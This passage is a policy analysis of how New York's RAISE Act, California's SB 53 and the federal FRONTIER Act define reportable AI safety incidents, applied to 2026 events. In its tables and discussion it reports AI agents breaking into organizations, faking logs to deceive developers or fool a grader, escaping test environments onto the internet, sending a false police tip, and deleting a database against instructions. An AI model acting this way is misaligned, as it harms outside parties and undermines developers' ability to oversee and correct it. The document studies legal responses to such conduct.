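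This is the clearest case in which neither text would require a report. The June 2025 text, in the New York State Senate copy, required developers to disclose each safety incident "affecting the frontier model", and a breach of salary records does not affect one. The intruders were acting on purpose, so it isn't clear that their agents did anything unrequested. Someone could argue that the messages might help a later intruder find the weights, but that is a guess about a future theft, not demonstrable evidence of critical harm. If the agents had reached the weights, only the June 2025 text might have required a report before anyone was hurt.

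### Verdicts

Each verdict depends on the quoted words. No official has applied the June 2025 text to these events, so every verdict in its column is an inference from the wording. In the other column, "inference" marks a verdict based only on the wording and the companies' accounts.

| Incident | June 2025 text (all inferences) | Enacted text and SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent reaches the internet, late May | Arguable: "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" | Not reportable on the known facts: "deceptive techniques" (inference) |
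| Attack on Hugging Face, July | Reportable: "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" | Arguable: "deceptive techniques" and "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena found it unclear; California's emergency office said no report was due |
| Claude's break-ins at three organizations | Reportable: "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" | Not reportable: "against the frontier developer". Mission Local also says SB 53 did not cover them |
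| False tip to the Philadelphia police | Not reportable: "increased risk of critical harm" | Not reportable: "against the frontier developer" (inference) |
| Claude's other actions on real websites | Arguable: "increased risk of critical harm" | Not reportable unless Claude deceived Anthropic: "deceptive techniques" (inference) |
| Research model's internet access, September | Arguable: "increased risk of critical harm" | Not reportable on the known facts: "causing death or bodily injury" (inference) |
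| Intrusion into Anthropic's business systems | Not reportable: "affecting the frontier model" | Not reportable: "model weights" (inference) |

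## August to December 2026: moves to widen, apply or displace the definition

After the summer's break-ins, OpenAI, two legal researchers and the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor proposed wider reporting duties. None of their proposals seems to have become law by early December 2026, so New York's enacted definition is still due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The state has begun hiring staff to apply it, and a bill in Congress would replace it with a much broader definition.

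### OpenAI's request to California

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had supported only after Governor Newsom signed it. According to The Next Web, OpenAI was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law. It wanted developers to monitor their models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. It defined these as conduct in which a model could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information.

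That definition closely fits the attack on Hugging Face, and it requires neither injury nor deception. But it covers only what a model does to an outsider. If a gang copied a model's weights, the gang, not the model, would be bypassing security, so the theft would still be reportable only after someone was hurt.

The duty to monitor could matter more than the definition, because a company that isn't watching its models learns of incidents late, as OpenAI did in July. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes OpenAI's request as going beyond reporting, to monitoring and stronger cybersecurity. It is less clear whether OpenAI wanted developers to report everything they found. Without a matching duty to report, the company would learn more from monitoring, but the state would not.

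Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties could create a "moat" around established companies, because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for them. He also thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had raised a similar objection with Newsom a year earlier, while asking for fewer state rules. The cost objection is much stronger against monitoring, which takes staff and computing power, than against a short report.

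OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, and Politico doubted that the changes could pass in time. No amendment to the incident definition seems to have followed.

### Wider proposals

Arnold and Llerena had already gone further in July. They would make developers report model theft and loss of control even if nobody was hurt. Beyond those events, they would base reporting on what is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as information that is unexpected, shows advanced ability in biology or hacking, or reveals a failure of safety or security.

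This would cover a case that even the June 2025 text left out, in which a developer's own testers find that a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. But a developer would have to guess what officials already believe, which is at least as hard as deciding whether a risk has "increased". Arnold and Llerena would have an agency refine the list by rule as officials learn more. They would also make reports easy to file, with a simple notice first if writing a full report would interfere with fixing the problem. Doubtful cases would then be easier to decide, because a company loses little by reporting one that turns out not to matter.

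In New York, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill at the end of October they call the RAISE Act 2.0 (S10731). It would require companies to report within 72 hours significant increases in a model's risk or in its ability to automate research, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). StateScoop mentions no change to the definition of a critical safety incident, so this duty may be separate from the existing one.

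As StateScoop describes it, the duty resembles the old evidence-of-risk test without the list of events. The nerve-agent finding would probably be reportable. A theft is less clearly reportable because it doesn't change what the model can do. It increases the danger to the public, but a developer could argue that it doesn't increase the model's own risk. If the sponsors want thefts reported, they would do better to name them explicitly.

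The bill would apply to companies that have spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years, even if they have not released a product. It would also have state-licensed examiners check companies' safety practices and risk assessments. Ben Snyder of Encode AI told StateScoop that this was one of the most important provisions, because regulators now depend largely on what companies volunteer and what employees reveal. An examiner might find an incident that a company had wrongly classified as minor.

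S10731 will lapse when the Legislature's two-year term ends on December 31, unless both houses pass it first. If it lapses, the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January.

### If one state changes its definition alone

Arnold and Llerena point out that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. New York wrote the definition into its own statute instead of referring to California's, so a change to either state's definition would not carry over to the other's.

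If California made every theft of model weights reportable in 2027 and New York did not, a developer whose weights were stolen would have 15 days to report the theft to California's emergency office but would not have to report it to DIGIT. New York officials might still learn of the theft if California's officials shared the report.

The mismatch would add little work for companies as long as one state's definition included everything in the other's, because a company could check the wider one first and usually stop there. It would add more work if each state's definition covered events that the other left out, as New York's old and new definitions do.

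Tech:NYC praised the match with California in December 2025 because it gave companies "clearer expectations" across state lines. That argument supported the narrower definition in 2025 only because California already had it. If California drops the injury requirement, the same argument will favor dropping it in New York. OpenAI's strategy, which it calls "reverse federalism", also relies on states copying each other, with compatible state rules eventually becoming a national standard.

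New York would find it harder to change the definition first, since Hochul insisted on California's approach in 2025. A separate duty to report increases in risk might avoid this problem, because it would add a requirement in New York while leaving the shared definition the same in both states.

### The offices that will apply the definition

On September 21, Hochul named Marc Gilman deputy director of DIGIT, in charge of putting the RAISE Act into effect. Spangler reports that Gilman is a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake. Staff from elsewhere in the Department of Financial Services were already working on the Act, according to *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026). The department's acting superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, said DIGIT was building a process to examine companies' safety frameworks. Hochul said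 she was considering more AI safety measures but did not announce a specific bill or rule.

DIGIT opened its online portal on November 10. In an announcement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the governor told large developers "to register with New York State by January 1, 2027". The announcement did not name any company the law covers, but the Act requires DIGIT to publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, so the public should learn the names before long.

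Registration is separate from incident reporting. Developers have to state on the incident form why an event qualifies, so the form's design could be the state's first interpretation of the definition. A checkbox for "loss of control" with two lines of explanation would give developers more guidance than the statute does.

On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it, according to EconoTimes. Because the unit will also develop policy proposals, it could suggest changes to the incident definition well before DIGIT's first annual report in 2028.

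Neither office seems to have published a rule, form or guidance that interprets "critical safety incident". With less than a month to go, developers don't know whether New York will treat a model that ignores a stop command for three seconds as out of control, or whether the exception for evaluations covers every safety test. The closest thing to an official interpretation is the brief explanation that California's emergency office gave for not requiring a report on the Hugging Face attack.

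A new rule in New York normally needs at least 60 days of public comment, so a binding answer on what counts as a safety incident is unlikely by January 1. Informal guidance could come sooner. The Department of Financial Services already publishes answers to common questions about its cybersecurity rules, and a similar page of sample safety incidents would be useful.

### Could DIGIT require reports of other events?

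Section 1429 of the enacted text, in the New York State Senate copy, authorizes DIGIT to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article". The office also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency, such as reporting information after a critical safety incident or sending safety frameworks to the office.

If DIGIT adopted a rule requiring large developers to report every confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights, whether or not anyone was hurt, the rule would create a new kind of report without changing the statutory definition.

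DIGIT could defend the rule by pointing to the word "additional". The Act already requires reports of critical safety incidents, so an additional requirement must cover something else. The list of examples is not exhaustive, since it begins with "including but not limited to". The rule would also serve the Legislature's stated aim of keeping the authorities informed of "emerging risks".

A developer would answer that the Legislature let DIGIT "adopt" rules to implement the Act but only "consider" additional requirements. DIGIT could reply that "consider" must include the power to act, because an office doesn't need a statute's permission to think about something. But the Act also has DIGIT recommend changes to the Legislature every year, so "consider" could mean deciding whether to recommend a requirement. The examples also support the developer's reading, because they mostly concern incidents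 that already qualify and documents that the Act already requires.

The developer's best argument is that the Legislature repealed the June 2025 text, which had made dangerous thefts reportable. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down smoking restrictions that a state health council had adopted after legislators repeatedly failed to agree on their own, holding that the council had made a policy choice that belonged to the Legislature. DIGIT's position looks worse than the council's because it would be restoring a duty that legislators had voted to remove. But the council had relied on a very general power to protect public health, while section 1429 specifically mentions additional reporting.

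DIGIT can probably ask for some information about events outside the definition, but a rule that recreated the June 2025 list with a 72-hour deadline would be at serious risk in court. It would be safer to require a quarterly count of thefts of model weights and containment failures, sent with the summaries on internal use, or to require developers to answer follow-up questions about incidents that qualify.

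Even a valid rule on thefts could be hard to enforce under the Act's penalty provisions. The penalty for failing to make an incident report applies to reports required by section 1422, so it would not cover one required only by a DIGIT rule. The attorney general would have to rely on the penalty for failing to transmit a document required "under this article", and a developer could dispute whether that phrase includes documents required by rule.

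The Act exempts reports of critical safety incidents from the public-records law, but a harmless theft is not such an incident, so a report of one would not be covered. If a journalist requested the report, DIGIT would have to rely on the law's general exceptions to withhold it. However, the Act also exempts "any report" that DIGIT sends to another government body, so forwarding the report to the attorney general might give it protection that it lacked in DIGIT's own files.

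### Reporting under a federal standard instead

The enacted text also lets developers meet New York's reporting duty by following a federal standard. The procedure has several steps:

1. DIGIT adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its requirements for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" New York's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
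2. A developer tells DIGIT that it intends to follow the federal standard.
3. The developer reports to the federal authorities and sends DIGIT a copy of each required report at the same time.
4. If the developer breaks the federal standard, it also violates the RAISE Act.
5. If the federal standard stops meeting the conditions, DIGIT must revoke the designation.

The standard could be a federal agency's voluntary guidance as well as binding federal law. If DIGIT designated such guidance, a developer that chose to follow it would then violate New York law by failing to comply.

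DIGIT could find it difficult to compare a federal standard with New York's. A federal rule might cover thefts that hurt nobody but allow 30 days to report them, making it stricter in one way and weaker in another. The Act does not specify how DIGIT should weigh the two. Since the Legislature fought to keep the 72-hour deadline, DIGIT would have good reason to reject a federal rule that gave developers ten times as long.

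If the federal definition were wider, New York could receive reports that its own law does not require, such as a copy of a federal report on a theft in which nobody was hurt. But developers decide whether to use this option, and a wider federal standard gives them a reason not to. A company that kept to New York's ordinary duty would still have to report the theft to the federal government, but it could leave DIGIT out and would not risk a New York penalty for a mistake in meeting the federal standard. The option therefore appeals most to companies when the federal standard is about the same as New York's, which is when DIGIT would learn the least from it.

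### The FRONTIER Act's definition

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representative Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) introduced it on July 23 with five cosponsors, including Lori Trahan (D-Mass.), according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Developers would report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, normally within 72 hours.

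The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident as New York but omits both injury requirements. Any "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights would count, as would any "loss of control of such model". The clause on weights has the same wording as the July 2025 version of SB 53, which California later narrowed.

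The bill also has the same flaw. It omits the injury requirement without adding an evidence-of-risk test in its place, so it covers trivial events as well as dangerous ones.

| Event, with nobody hurt | June 2025 text | Enacted text | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy the weights of a model that gives expert help with nerve agents | Reportable | Not reportable | Reportable |
| An engineer opens a file of weights without the right permission, out of curiosity | Not reportable | Not reportable | Reportable |
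| A model gets out of a test environment and onto the internet | Reportable if it is evidence of increased risk | Only if the model deceives its developer and shows materially increased risk | Reportable if this is a loss of control |
| A customer's coding agent deletes a database it was told to leave alone | Probably not reportable | Not reportable | Arguably reportable |
| A filter on pathogen questions fails for two days | Reportable | Not reportable | Probably not reportable |

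The attack on Hugging Face was a loss of control on any sensible reading, so it would almost certainly have been reportable under the FRONTIER Act, whether the agents had faked their logs to deceive OpenAI or only to fool a grader.

The database case shows the drawback of that simplicity. The bill does not define loss of control, and coding agents ignore instructions often enough that a literal reading could overwhelm the Under Secretary with reports. The Under Secretary could reduce the problem with guidance, but a short definition in the bill would be better. The failed filter shows the opposite weakness. The sponsors started from California's four categories, so they did not restore New York's old clauses on failed controls and unauthorized use.

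The bill also changes the definition of catastrophic risk from "expert-level assistance" with a weapon to assistance that is "not publicly available", and adds cyber weapons to the list. If a model wrote code that human hackers then used to attack a power grid, the danger could count as a catastrophic risk under the federal bill. New York's text covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision.

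### What would happen to New York's definition

The FRONTIER Act would probably end New York's reporting duty. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. It says the provision is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, so the word "new" probably would not protect existing laws. An earlier draft from June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July summary mentions no time limit.

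If the bill passed in that form, the option to follow a federal standard would no longer matter, because developers would have no New York reporting duty to satisfy. The bill lets state attorneys general opt in to receive federal incident reports and sue developers that break the reporting rules. If James opted in, her office would receive those reports, including ones about thefts that New York's own law does not require anyone to report. Under the RAISE Act, her office sees incident reports only if DIGIT forwards them.

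The arrangement has weak points. State attorneys general would opt in under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write, so an unsympathetic official could delay the reports by not writing the regulations. The Under Secretary would also have 180 days to set up a reporting channel. If the bar on state laws took effect immediately, developers might have neither a working federal channel nor a state reporting duty for up to six months.

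For weight theft and loss of control, New York would give up its own narrow definition and share a much wider federal one. That would be a good exchange if the federal office worked properly. The state would lose more in other ways, because it could no longer add a reporting duty like the one in the RAISE Act 2.0.

The FRONTIER Act has not come close to passing. On August 24, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a supporter, was still pushing for a committee to consider it in September and wanted to add language on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill does not appear to have had a floor vote since then.

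The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, two days after New York's reporting duty begins, though its sponsors can reintroduce it. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, expects a national law in the first part of 2027, The Next Web reported. The White House also objects to what an official described to Spangler as "a patchwork of conflicting state laws", but wanting a single national rule does not mean supporting this bill.
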